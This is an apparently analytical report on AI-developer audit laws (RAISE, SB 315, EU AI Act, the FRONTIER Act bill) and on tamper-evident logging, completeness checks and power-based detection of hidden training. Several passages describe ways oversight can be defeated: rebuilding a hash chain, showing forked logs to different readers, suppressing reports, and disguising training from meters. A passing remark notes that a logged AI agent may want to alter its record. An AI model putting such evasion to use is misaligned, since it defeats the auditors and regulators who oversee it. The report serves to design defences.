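New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. METR describes it as close to SB 53, but with a more detailed framework and a 72-hour deadline for most incident reports, which go to the state's Department of Financial Services. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 went further on records, requiring developers to record their tests in enough detail for a third party to replicate them and to keep that information for as long as the model was in use plus five years. Later amendments replaced most of that version with language modelled on California's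 law.

Illinois' SB 315 also starts on 1 January 2027 and has a 72-hour deadline. Its main innovation is an annual independent audit of each large developer, starting on 1 January 2028. The auditor must understand frontier model safety and have no financial interest in the developer, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The developer must provide all reasonably necessary materials, but it may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies.

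The auditor then writes a report on whether the developer substantially complied with the Act's rules on frameworks and transparency reports. The report must explain any material deviations, recommend corrections and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It keeps the full report for as long as the model is deployed plus five years. METR calls this a procedural audit, because the auditor checks whether the developer followed its process and does not judge whether the model is safe.

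In the invented case, the model passed only after the testers had changed the questions. An auditor could report the switch as a deviation if the framework specified the questions, but if it mentioned only "the novice-help score", the company arguably complied. The auditor would also need to find out about the April test, and SB 315 does not prescribe a log that would contain it. A company with poor records might at least get a poor assessment of its internal controls, giving it some reason to improve them.

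The EU AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or control a medical device. Under Article 12, these systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The logged events must help people spot risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and Article 26 places the same duty on the organisation that uses the system. Authorities can obtain the provider's logs with a reasoned request. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

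These logs begin only when the system starts operating, like the recorders that Falco and colleagues proposed. The only people Article 12 requires a log to identify are those who verified a match in remote biometric identification. None of the three articles requires tamper evidence, whereas US broker-dealers must already keep electronic records in a form that prevents or reveals changes. Six months is also a short time to keep logs, so a rejected applicant who sues a year later may find that the employer has lawfully deleted the log.

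The EU's 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the duties for high-risk AI until 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

| Law | Record | Retention period | Reader | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | | | | |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 and Annex XI | Technical documentation of the model | None in the Act; ten years from market release under the Code | AI Office and national authorities, on request | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
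| EU Code, Safety and Security chapter | Risk report for each model, evaluations, key decisions | Ten years from market release for evaluations and safeguards | AI Office | As above |
| EU Code, serious incidents | Incident reports and supporting documentation | At least five years | AI Office | As above |
| California SB 53 | Framework, model reports, incident reports, internal-use summaries | Five years, for redacted text only | Public; Office of Emergency Services for incidents and internal use | 1 January 2026 |
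| **Not yet in force** | | | | |
| New York RAISE Act | Much as SB 53, with a more detailed framework | Modelled on SB 53 | Public; Department of Financial Services for incidents | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much as SB 53, plus an annual audit report | Audit report: deployment plus five years | Public and state officials see a redacted copy | 1 January 2027; framework and audits 1 January 2028 |
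| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Automatic logs of high-risk systems | At least six months | Authorities, on reasoned request | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

### Who would audit the developers?

In California's 2025–26 legislative session, early versions of SB 813 proposed that the state designate private organisations to certify developers' safety measures, and that certification help a developer defend itself in court. AB 1405, from the same session, proposed requiring AI auditors to enrol on a public register and giving people a way to report an auditor's misconduct. Neither bill would by itself have imposed a general duty on developers to keep logs, and neither is among the frontier AI laws that METR summarised in July 2026.

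On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The Accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, so an auditor whom the company turns away has no legal right to see anything.

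The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, a bill before Congress, would create such a right. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. Its annual compliance audit closely resembles Illinois', including the retention period, and would give the auditor access to "all materials, records, personnel, systems". Access to personnel would let an auditor question the tester who knew about the April run. The audit would cover developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, so it would reach heavily funded companies that earn too little to meet California's threshold.

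The largest developers would also have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Department of Commerce. It would judge whether their safeguards were adequate, which Illinois' auditors do not do. It would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months, and list any limits on its access. Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, including theft of weights or loss of control that injured nobody. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a new violation, so a 30-day breach could cost $30 million. The bill's transparency and audit rules do not require tamper-evident logs.

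Section 9(b) is the most disputed part. It would stop states from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" regarding risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. Despite the word "new", the sponsors evidently meant to include laws that states have already passed, since the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the clause's targets. If Congress passed this version soon, Illinois' audits might never begin.

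Trahan has since changed course. On 19 November she released an outline that would let state laws more protective than the bill survive, an approach called floor preemption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text by the end of the month. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the problem of who would decide which laws are more protective. Illinois' auditors, for example, would check a developer's transparency reports as well as its framework, while the federal compliance audit as introduced covers only the framework. But the federal bill adds the verification organisations, so a court could reasonably find either one more protective.

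The bill's prospects are uncertain. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). By 1 December he had not agreed to Trahan's changes, and she was considering proceeding without him, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would also add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic has circulated a rival draft that would likewise override some state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports.

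Congress had still passed no comprehensive AI law on 2 December, when Keith (2026) covered a debate about federal AI rules in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argued that companies need one standard across all 50 states. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that Congress should match the strongest state protections. The two positions are compatible if the federal standard is strict enough, but the current Congress has little time to write one because its term ends in early January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

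## Making the log tamper-evident

Suppose someone at the company in the invented case wants to change the recorded April score from 24 to 19. Engineers have several ways to make such a change detectable, most of them developed between about 1990 and 2010. Some work only against an intruder or a single dishonest employee. The company itself is harder to catch, because it runs the computers, holds the keys and can recalculate anything it calculated before. To catch it, an outsider has to keep something the company can't change.

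### Hashes and hash chains

The simplest method is to store a hash beside each entry. If an auditor hashes an entry again and gets a different value, the entry has changed. This detects disk errors and careless edits, but not changes by someone who can also replace the stored hash. It also doesn't detect when an entry is removed along with its hash, or when two entries and their hashes swap places.

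A hash chain links the entries together. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in *NovaFabric*, traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta, two researchers who wanted to prove when a document existed. Each hash covers both the entry and the hash before it:

h_i = H(e_i ‖ h_{i−1})

Here H is the hash function, e_i is the entry at position *i*, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. A change to the third entry changes the third hash and therefore every later one. An auditor can now detect a deletion, insertion or swap in the middle of the log as well as an edit.

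The end of the chain is weaker. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) describe a prototype that logs the actions of AI agents. They tampered with a log of 10,000 invented events at ten positions. The chain alone exposed edits and deletions at nine of them but missed those at the last entry, because there was no later entry whose hash would stop matching.

The simulated tamperer in this test did not recompute the later hashes, but a real one might. The prototype takes about 48 millionths of a second to record an event, so anyone with full access could change an entry and rebuild the whole chain in about half a second. The rebuilt chain would pass every internal check. An auditor could detect the change only by comparing the chain with a hash saved before the change and kept out of the tamperer's reach. One recent hash is enough, since it depends on every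 entry before it.

### Keys that the computer destroys

Schneier and Kelsey proposed a defence in 1999 against an intruder who takes over the logging computer. The computer gives each entry a tag, which it calculates with a secret key. It then replaces the key with the key's own hash and destroys the old one:

tag_i = MAC(K_i, h_i), then K_{i+1} = H(K_i)

A message authentication code (MAC) is a keyed hash that nobody can calculate without the key. Each entry's key is a hash of the previous entry's key, so an intruder who breaks in at entry 1,000 and finds the current key can work out all the later ones. But nobody can reverse a hash, so the intruder can't recover the key for entry 999 or forge its MAC. A trusted person who kept the first key somewhere else can recalculate all the keys and check every MAC.

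This method protects entries written before the break-in, but the intruder can write whatever they like afterwards. They can also delete the most recent entries, so the log seems to have stopped early. The method doesn't protect against a company that keeps the first key, because the company can recalculate every tag. If an outside auditor holds the key instead, the auditor could forge entries too, so a court might wonder whether the company or the auditor forged an entry.

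### An eight-entry Merkle tree

To check one entry in a chain, an auditor has to recalculate every hash from that entry to one they trust. In a log with a billion entries, this is slow and requires access to far more of the log than that entry. A Merkle tree avoids both problems.

Crosby and Wallach worked out how to use such trees for logs, and Certificate Transparency put them into use across the web. Web browsers rely on certificates to confirm that a site is genuine, and the authorities that issue certificates sometimes issue one to the wrong party. Certificate Transparency records certificates in public logs, where a site's owner can spot one that they never requested. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, define the tree for a list of *n* entries, D_n, as follows:

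- For one entry: MTH({d_0}) = H(0x00 ‖ d_0)
- For more than one: MTH(D_n) = H(0x01 ‖ MTH(D[0:k]) ‖ MTH(D[k:n])), where *k* is the largest power of two smaller than *n*

MTH stands for Merkle tree hash. The software splits the list in two, hashes each part by the same rule and hashes the two results together. The single bytes 0x00 and 0x01 prevent anyone from passing off a hash inside the tree as an entry.

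A toy hash lets the reader do this by hand. To hash a score, multiply it by 7, add 3 and keep the last two digits. To combine two hashes, take 3 times the left one plus 7 times the right one, add 1 and again keep the last two digits. The log below holds eight test scores, and the third is the April score that somebody wants to change.

| Level of the tree | Original log | Log with entry 3 altered |
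|---|---|---|
| Scores | 12, 8, **24**, 15, 19, 11, 6, 17 | 12, 8, **19**, 15, 19, 11, 6, 17 |
| Hash of each entry | 87, 59, **71**, 08, 36, 80, 45, 22 | 87, 59, **36**, 08, 36, 80, 45, 22 |
| Hash of each pair | 75, **70**, 69, 90 | 75, **65**, 69, 90 |
| Hash of each half | **16**, 38 | **81**, 38 |
| Top hash | **15** | **10** |

The change alters one hash at each level, including the top hash, which goes from 15 to 10. Anyone who recorded the original top hash will notice the difference.

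Suppose an auditor kept the top hash, 15, and wants to check entry 3 without seeing the other scores. The company provides the entry and three hashes: 08 for entry 4, 75 for the first pair and 38 for the second half. This is an inclusion proof. The auditor hashes the score of 24 and gets 71. Combining 71 with 08 gives 70, combining 75 with 70 gives 16, and combining 16 with 38 gives 15, which matches. If the company claims the score was 19, the same steps give 36, 65, 81 and finally 10, so the check fails.

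A consistency proof shows that a log has changed only by having entries added at the end. When the log had four entries, its top hash was 16. An auditor who kept that hash needs only one more, 38, to confirm that the eight-entry log begins with the same four entries, because 16 and 38 combine to give 15, the eight-entry log's top hash. Less convenient sizes need more hashes. In Laurie and colleagues' seven-entry example, an auditor who kept the top hash from three entries needs four more.

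The toy hash is useless for security because a company that had altered the April score could give the auditor 23 in place of 38. Since 16 and 23 combine to 10, the auditor would accept the altered log. With a real hash function such as SHA-256, which has 2^256 possible outputs, nobody knows a practical way to find such a number.

Proofs grow slowly with the log. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to an inclusion proof, so the proof for a log of a billion entries (about 2^30) has 30 hashes. At 32 bytes each, those hashes take up 960 bytes, less than half a page of plain text. A consistency proof for the same log needs at most 31 hashes.

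### Signed tree heads, timestamps and witnesses

So far the auditor has only a number in a notebook, and the company could deny having provided it. A signed tree head, in which the company signs the top hash and the number of entries with its private key, removes this excuse because anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If the company signs two heads for eight entries with different top hashes, 15 and 10, the signatures prove its misconduct. But as Seyedkazemi Ardebili points out, whoever holds the key can sign a false record that no later check will expose.

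The company can also put any date it likes on a tree head. To prove that the head existed by a certain time, it can send the head's hash to an outside timestamping authority, which adds the time, signs the result and returns it. If Hargrove, the vice-president who approved the launch, wrote the reasons in July, after the model had caused harm, the company would have no May timestamp for them. But the company could get May timestamps for two versions of the log, one with Osei's objection and one without, and decide later which to show.

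Laurie and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in Certificate Transparency, where a dishonest operator can show different versions of a log to different readers. The paper leaves the remedy to others, so readers still have to trust a third party, the operator of each log.

One remedy is to have witnesses countersign the log's tree heads. Each witness stores the last tree head it signed for a log. When the company sends a new head, it includes a consistency proof, and the witness countersigns only if the proof shows that the new log extends the old one. Readers reject any head without enough countersignatures. The witness handles a few hundred bytes of hashes at a time and never receives the log entries.

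Requiring more countersignatures makes it harder to get two conflicting heads accepted. If there are five witnesses and readers require four signatures on each head, two conflicting heads would need eight signatures, so at least three witnesses must have signed both. If readers require only three, a single dishonest witness could be enough. NovaFabric, the system that Seyedkazemi Ardebili describes, uses a witness protocol that Syta and colleagues designed. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2025), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, would build the same idea into web certificates by having other parties check and sign a certificate authority's log.

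Bindschaedler and colleagues made a second, internally consistent version of a log, branching off at ten different points. Without an outside record, neither the hash chain nor the Merkle tree detected the second version at any of these points. Comparing it with top hashes that the recorder had published elsewhere detected it all ten times. This is the most relevant result for AI developers, since a company that wanted to rewrite its own history would probably produce this kind of log. The test was a single run on synthetic data, but the result follows from the mathematics.

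A company can still rewrite recent entries before it sends the next head to the witnesses. If it sends heads once a month, it has up to a month to do so. Outsiders need to agree on a schedule with the company and treat a late head as a warning.

### Four ways to keep the log

Hashes can show that someone changed the April score, but they can't recover the original 24. The usual way to preserve the original is write-once storage, which US brokers have long used. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer storage that locks records until a set date, and NovaFabric can use any of the three. But a company could still prepare a second, cleaner log in another storage account and show auditors that one.

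The other options put some or all of the evidence outside the company. The company can run its own log and send tree heads to witnesses, or pay a third party to hold the log. It can also anchor the log in a public blockchain by writing the top hash into a shared ledger that no single party controls.

| Option | Cost | What outsiders learn | Whom outsiders must trust | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
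| Write-once storage | Fees for storing a full copy until the set date | Nothing | The storage provider, and the company to show the right log | A second log elsewhere |
| Company-run log with outside witnesses | Low: a few hashes per tree head, plus the witnesses' running costs | Top hash, number of entries, timing | Enough of the witnesses | The company can lose or withhold the entries |
| Log held by a third party | Service fees | The entries, or only their hashes | The third party | It may leak the entries or collude with the company |
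| Public blockchain anchor | From a fraction of a cent to several dollars per anchor | Top hash and timing | That the blockchain keeps running and nobody can reverse it | The company can lose or withhold the entries |

Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that a blockchain is worthwhile when two parties have a dispute and haven't agreed on a neutral intermediary, because every other arrangement requires them to agree beforehand whose signature or log to trust. For internal audits, they consider a hash chain with write-once storage enough. For a company with a known auditor, they think an outside log or a timestamping authority may be simpler and cheaper. Even with a blockchain, readers have to know which account belongs to the company, because otherwise it could anchor two logs from two accounts.

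The main readers of an AI developer's log would be regulators and auditors, who can name the witnesses in advance, so the blockchain's chief advantage matters less. The developer also has trade secrets to protect. A company-run log with outside witnesses and a write-once copy of the entries therefore looks like the best choice for most developers. Outsiders would learn how quickly the log grows, which could be a sign of an approaching launch, but the company can hide this by sending heads at fixed times and padding the log with blank entries.

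### What recent systems cost to run

Three prototypes from August and September 2026 give some idea of the cost. None of them ran at a frontier developer.

*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) measures the overhead of ensuring that a log entry survives a crash. Software usually writes to fast memory first and to disk a little later. If it confirms an entry before writing it to disk, a power failure between the two steps erases the entry. Beshane's single-author prototype checks each AI request against a rule, logs the decision and returns a signed receipt stating whether the disk had confirmed saving the record.

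Beshane ran the prototype on one Apple M4 Pro computer with four parallel threads, prompts of 2,048 bytes and one simple text-matching rule. Each figure is the median of 20 runs of 1,000 requests. Without waiting for the disk, the prototype took 0.14 milliseconds per request and handled about 27,000 a second. When it waited, it took 16 milliseconds and handled about 240 a second. Eight threads were no faster than one, because the software has to write entries one at a time to keep them in order. Building and signing a Merkle tree for 100,000 records took only 97 milliseconds, and checking an inclusion proof took about 4 millionths of a second.

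At 240 entries a second, one such machine could save about 21 million entries a day. The earlier estimate for a large developer was about 6 million a day without customer requests, so a single machine could handle the average load, though perhaps not the peaks. Logging a billion customer requests a day would require nearly 50 machines, or software that saves many entries to disk at once. A delay of 16 milliseconds doesn't matter for a release approval.

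These figures need independent confirmation. Beshane reports that the released prototype of an earlier paper on the same system did not reproduce the paper's performance claims, and rebuilt the system as a result. The new version is more modest, and Beshane acknowledges that a dishonest signer could still show different histories to different readers because the prototype has no witnesses.

Agent Flight Recorder is about 1,500 lines of Python. In 30 runs of 10,000 synthetic events on one Apple computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, the full system took a median of 48 microseconds (millionths of a second) per event and used 512 bytes of storage for each. Plain logging took 20 microseconds and 272 bytes. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe all 48 microseconds as added time, but the system adds only about 28 to plain logging. They also replayed 38 events from real coding agents, where the system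 added about 14 microseconds.

To estimate the cost of anchoring, the researchers measured the computation used by each of 100 transactions on a blockchain test network, then applied assumed prices. With one anchor for every 100 events, 100,000 events would cost $6,885 on Ethereum itself and $2.30 on a cheaper network that bundles transactions before settling them on Ethereum. Because the cost depends on the number of anchors rather than the number of entries, a developer that anchored its entire log every hour would pay about $60,000 a year on Ethereum or $20 on the cheaper network, at the same assumed prices. The researchers did not test witnesses or timestamping authorities for comparison.

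NovaFabric is another single-author project, and Seyedkazemi Ardebili calls it experimental. It packages a complete agent run into one signed, timestamped file with a place in a Merkle log. In a load test, 314 small virtual machines in ten regions sent files to one server with eight processors. The server lost nothing, but it never handled more than about 62 requests a second, and the slowest 1 per cent of requests took at least 26.8 seconds. Seyedkazemi Ardebili attributes the limit to software that handled requests one at a time, so a better design might raise it considerably.

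In separate tests, NovaFabric's verification rejected all three kinds of tampering that Seyedkazemi Ardebili tried. Nobody outside the project has yet checked one of its evidence packages with independent software, although NovaFabric is designed to allow this.

When logging fails, Beshane's prototype stops accepting requests, whereas Seyedkazemi Ardebili's NovaFabric lets the agent continue and drops or summarises events under a stated policy. A developer could reasonably use both approaches, blocking a release until the approval is safely on disk but letting a routine agent continue through a brief fault and recording that entries are missing.

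### Standards for signed records

If every developer invented its own format, auditors would need different software for each. The IETF has published a general design called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust). *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) became a Proposed Standard, the first level of the IETF's standards track, in June 2026. Certificate Transparency 2.0 has only experimental status.

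SCITT is meant for records about software, but Birkholz and colleagues include security test results, release approvals and deployment records among their examples, and an AI developer needs much the same. It works in four steps:

1. An issuer, such as the testing team, signs a statement about a particular product.
2. A transparency service checks the signature and applies its published rules for accepting statements.
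3. The service adds the statement to an append-only log.
4. It returns a receipt, which anyone with the service's public key can check offline.

The receipt contains an inclusion proof. The sample in the standard comes from a log with eight entries and has three hashes, like the proof for the April score. A companion standard, *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* (Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, June 2026), covers the receipt format.

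A developer that wants to keep its test results secret can register only their hashes, though the order and timing of the statements may still reveal something to the service. SCITT requires the service to show everyone the same log but doesn't specify how, so a regulator that adopted SCITT would still have to decide whether to require witnesses.

*Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)* (Kamimura, 2026) proposes a way to apply SCITT and related standards to decisions by AI systems. VAP is an individual draft, which anyone can submit, and the IETF has not endorsed it. The current version dates from July 2026 and expires on 22 January 2027 unless Kamimura renews it. It defines no new protocol. Its most useful recommendation is that a log's operator regularly publish the top hash somewhere the operator doesn't control, perhaps hourly or daily, to guard against the operator and the transparency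 service colluding to rebuild the log.

VAP would do little to document the launch in the hypothetical case, because it covers what a deployed system decides, not how people trained or approved it. Kamimura also overstates the legal need for VAP, wrongly claiming that Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires tamper-evident storage from August 2026.

### Erasing personal data without breaking the log

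Logs contain personal data, such as the names of testers and the text of customers' requests. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their data erased in many circumstances. But if a company deletes an entry from a Merkle tree, the top hash no longer matches, and an auditor can't tell a lawful deletion from a cover-up.

The usual solution is to keep the data out of the tree. The company encrypts each record with a separate key, stores it elsewhere and logs only a hash. To erase a record, the company destroys its key, which makes the encrypted text unreadable even in forgotten backups and leaves the hash in place. If entry 3 in the worked example had held a customer's request, erasing the request would leave its hash, 71, in the tree, and the proofs for the other seven entries would still work.

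The company has to destroy every copy of the key and anything that could regenerate it. Agent Flight Recorder derives its keys in two steps, from a master secret to a key for each batch of events, and from that to a key for each event:

K_t = HKDF(master, batch_t), k_{t,i} = HKDF(K_t, event_i)

HKDF is a standard function that always gives the same output for the same input. This lets the company show an auditor three events out of a thousand by handing over three keys. But deleting an event's key doesn't erase the event, because anyone with the batch key can recalculate the key. Bindschaedler and colleagues say the company must destroy or replace the batch key material. Anyone with the master secret could regenerate the batch key by the same formula, so the company has to deal with the master secret too. An independent random key for each record is simpler to erase, but the company then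 has many more keys to look after.

Beshane warns that hashing does not keep short or predictable records confidential. If a record contains only a score from 0 to 100, anyone can hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matches. Anyone with a list of employees can identify a hashed name the same way. The company can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before hashing it, and destroying that number when it destroys the key.

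It is unsettled whether all this counts as erasure under the GDPR. Kamimura describes key destruction as effective deletion, but Bindschaedler and colleagues say the answer depends on the jurisdiction, how long the company keeps data and whether someone could link the remaining details to a person. An entry that still shows a time, a tool and an account number may identify a customer even after its content is gone. The GDPR also has exceptions, including for records that another law requires a company to keep, so Hargrove probably could not demand the erasure of a release approval covered by such a law.

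A company could also use key destruction to get rid of evidence, for example by destroying the key to the April test report and citing privacy. The surviving hash would prove that the report had existed, but nobody could read it. The company should therefore log each key destruction as a separate entry, with the reason and the approver's name. It should also keep personal data separate from test results and approvals, so that it can erase a person's details without erasing those records.

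## Checking that the log is complete and true

A hash chain protects whatever the company put into it, including a false history. If nobody entered the April test in the invented case, an auditor who checks every proof will find nothing wrong. Kamimura calls this problem integrity without completeness, because an auditor can't tell whether nothing happened in a given week or its entries are missing.

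Kamimura's framework relies partly on Merkle proofs to solve this. Such proofs can expose a deleted entry, but an event that never reached the log leaves nothing for them to cover. An auditor has to look for four different faults:

| Fault | Example | Main checks | What they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody logged the event | The April test is missing | Numbered entries, heartbeats, comparison with outside records | Work done entirely outside the logged systems |
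| Someone logged it late | Hargrove writes the May reasons in July | No job starts without a receipt from the log | Jobs started by another route |
| Someone logged it falsely | A tester enters a score of 24 as 19 | A second signer, automatic recording | Collusion, false inputs |
| Someone changed or disabled the logging software | The software skips one team's tests | Signed reports from hardware | Hardware flaws, computers that never ran the software |

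### Missing and late entries

Logging software can number its entries, so a reader who sees entry 4,181 followed by 4,183 knows that 4,182 is missing. Beshane's prototype checks the whole sequence whenever it restarts and rejects a log with a gap. Numbering works best if each computer numbers its own entries before sending them, because the auditor can then detect entries lost on the way. But an event that nobody reports leaves no gap in the numbers, as when nobody at Boeing recorded work on a door plug that later blew out in flight.

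Heartbeats are entries that the software writes at fixed intervals, perhaps every minute, even when nothing has happened. Without them, an auditor can't tell whether a gap in the log means that nothing happened or that entries were suppressed. *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (Nagaraj, 2026) simulates a system that reports only when a model's behaviour has changed by a set amount. Over 500 steps, a frozen model produced no reports, a slowly changing one produced 29 and a fast-changing one produced 128. A company that suppressed its reports would therefore look like one with a frozen model. With heartbeats, the auditor would notice that the reports had stopped. But heartbeats show only that the logging software was running, and the testers may have worked on a computer without it.

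Late entries are easier to catch if the company regularly sends tree heads to its witnesses. If a test dated 14 April first appears under a June head, someone logged it late or gave it a false date.

The company can also prevent late entries by programming the software that assigns jobs to chips to wait for a signed receipt from the log before starting a training run or safety test. Beshane's prototype can apply a similar rule to single AI requests, and the short delay would matter even less for a training run that lasts weeks.

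This rule fails if an engineer can start a job by another route, a case Beshane explicitly excludes. It also makes log failures expensive. If a chip costs $2 an hour, 10,000 idle chips waste $20,000 an hour, so engineers will want an emergency override. The company could require a second person to approve each override, and could log the override as soon as the logging system recovers.

Receipts are more useful if employees keep copies, because anyone who holds a receipt can challenge the company to produce the matching entry. For example, a tester with a receipt for the April test could prove that the log once contained an entry for that test.

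### False entries

A log entry can be on time, correctly numbered and validly signed, and still be a lie. Staff at nuclear plants, for example, have signed for reactor inspections they had not carried out. Two-person sign-off makes such lies harder. To confirm more than that they have read the entry, the second signer needs separate evidence, such as the model's raw answers, and should mark a sample of them again.

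The two testers who sign also need to be independent. Suppose a manager who wants a false score has a one-in-ten chance of persuading each tester. If the testers decide independently, the chance of persuading both is one in a hundred. If both depend on that manager for promotion, the chance could be close to one in ten.

Another option is to have software write the entry instead of a person. In *AIBoMGen* (2026), a prototype for small models that work with tables and images, engineers submit a training job and the platform writes a signed record with hashes of the data and the finished model. This prevents an engineer from entering the wrong dataset by hand. But the record doesn't show whether a file labelled "filtered" was actually filtered, and an AI developer would probably run the platform itself.

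### Changed or disabled logging software

All of these checks depend on the logging software. Beshane's prototype does not protect against an administrator who replaces the code, keys and logs together. The party being logged may also be an AI agent with a reason to alter the record, so it must not control the log.

Hardware attestation lets an auditor check which software a computer is running. It uses a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that even the computer's administrator should not be able to read or alter. The check has four steps:

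1. The auditor sends a random number, so that the company can't reuse an old report.
2. The protected hardware hashes the software it has loaded.
3. It signs that hash and the random number with a key built into the chip.
4. The auditor, or a specialist who does this for auditors, checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved version.

Nagaraj proposes running training and customer requests inside such hardware, which would sign a report of every change to the weights. He proves that a company could not then serve an unreported model undetected if three assumptions hold: the hardware works correctly and keeps its key secret, every output the auditor accepts carries the hardware's signature, and nothing alters an output after it leaves the hardware. The first is a lot to assume. *OVIG* (2026), a proposal for checking training, calls hardware attestation "important but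 incomplete" because flaws in the chip and attacks from the surrounding computer remain possible.

Attestation also covers only the computers that take part. An auditor who receives valid reports from 9,000 chips learns nothing about another 1,000 that the company didn't mention, so the auditor needs an independent count of the chips.

### Does the log account for the computing?

An auditor can compare the computation in the log with what the company's chips could have done. The estimate depends on utilisation, the share of a chip's maximum speed that its work actually uses. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and runs them at 40 per cent utilisation for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds:

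10,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10^25 operations

If the logged runs total 8 × 10^24 operations, about 2.4 × 10^24 are missing, or 23 per cent of the estimate.

There are many innocent explanations. Chips break down or wait for work, and after a crash engineers repeat everything since the last checkpoint. The company may have served customers or run small experiments that it doesn't log as training. The chips may also have been slow. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) cites measurements in which overheating, congested networks and other faults cut training speed by tens of per cent, for anything from tens of seconds to hours.

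More suspicious explanations include an unlogged training run and a logged run that continued after its recorded end. The company may have understated a run's size to stay below a legal threshold, or someone may have used the chips without permission.

The assumed utilisation matters a great deal:

| Assumed utilisation | Estimated operations | Unexplained operations | Share of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
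| 30% | 7.8 × 10^24 | None; the log exceeds the estimate by 0.2 × 10^24 | −3% |
| 35% | 9.1 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 12% |
| 40% | 10.4 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^24 | 23% |
| 45% | 11.7 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 31% |
| 50% | 13.0 × 10^24 | 5.0 × 10^24 | 38% |

The gap disappears if utilisation was about 31 per cent. An auditor who knows only that utilisation was between 30 and 50 per cent cannot tell whether the log is complete or omits more than a third of the work.

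Counting chip-hours avoids much of this uncertainty. The 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days, and a good log records how many chips each job used and when it started and ended. If the logged jobs cover 7 million chip-hours, the missing operations are probably due to slow chips or to jobs that did more than the log records. If they cover only 5.6 million, the auditor should ask what the chips did for the other 1.6 million.

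When a company rents its chips, the cloud provider's bill gives an independent total of the hours. A company that owns its data centre has no such bill, so the auditor would need purchase records or a physical count. Neither method covers chips that the auditor doesn't know about.

Reconciliation can reveal a large unlogged training run but not a safety test, which uses too little computation to stand out. Suppose the April test had 200 questions with ten attempts each, and each answer took 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). A model that uses 100 billion weights for each token, with about two operations per weight, would need 2 × 10^18 operations for the whole test. The 10,000 chips could do that in half a second.

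### What power use can show

Electricity meters are attractive because an outsider can install one and protect it from the company. However, Kimpson and colleagues say a month's total energy use only weakly bounds the amount of computation when an operator is trying to deceive. They look instead at how power use varies over time. In a large training run, the chips alternate between calculating, which uses a lot of power, and exchanging results, which uses less. This cycle repeats about once a second, while the power used to answer customers varies less regularly.

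Their software looks for this rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. In simulations with a meter that took at least two readings a second, it detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. They then simulated eight ways to hide training. Only one seriously weakened detection, and the software caught 87 per cent of runs that used the strongest form of that method when it monitored them for a full day. In a small experiment with real training, a run hidden this way needed 93 per cent more computation to reach the same result.

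These figures come from simulated data centres, and the inference part of the simulation is the researchers' own untested model. The software also recognises training only by its rhythm, so other regular work can set it off. A frontier developer trains models all the time, so an alarm at its main training site would mean little. The method would be more useful at a site where, according to the log, the company only serves customers.

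In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of current measurements from a GPU, the type of chip most used for AI. Software that had learned only what permitted work looks like flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the time windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. But if the operator secretly trained a model while the software was learning, it could later miss hidden training without any warning, so an inspector would have to supervise the recording it learns from.

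### Proving how a developer made a model

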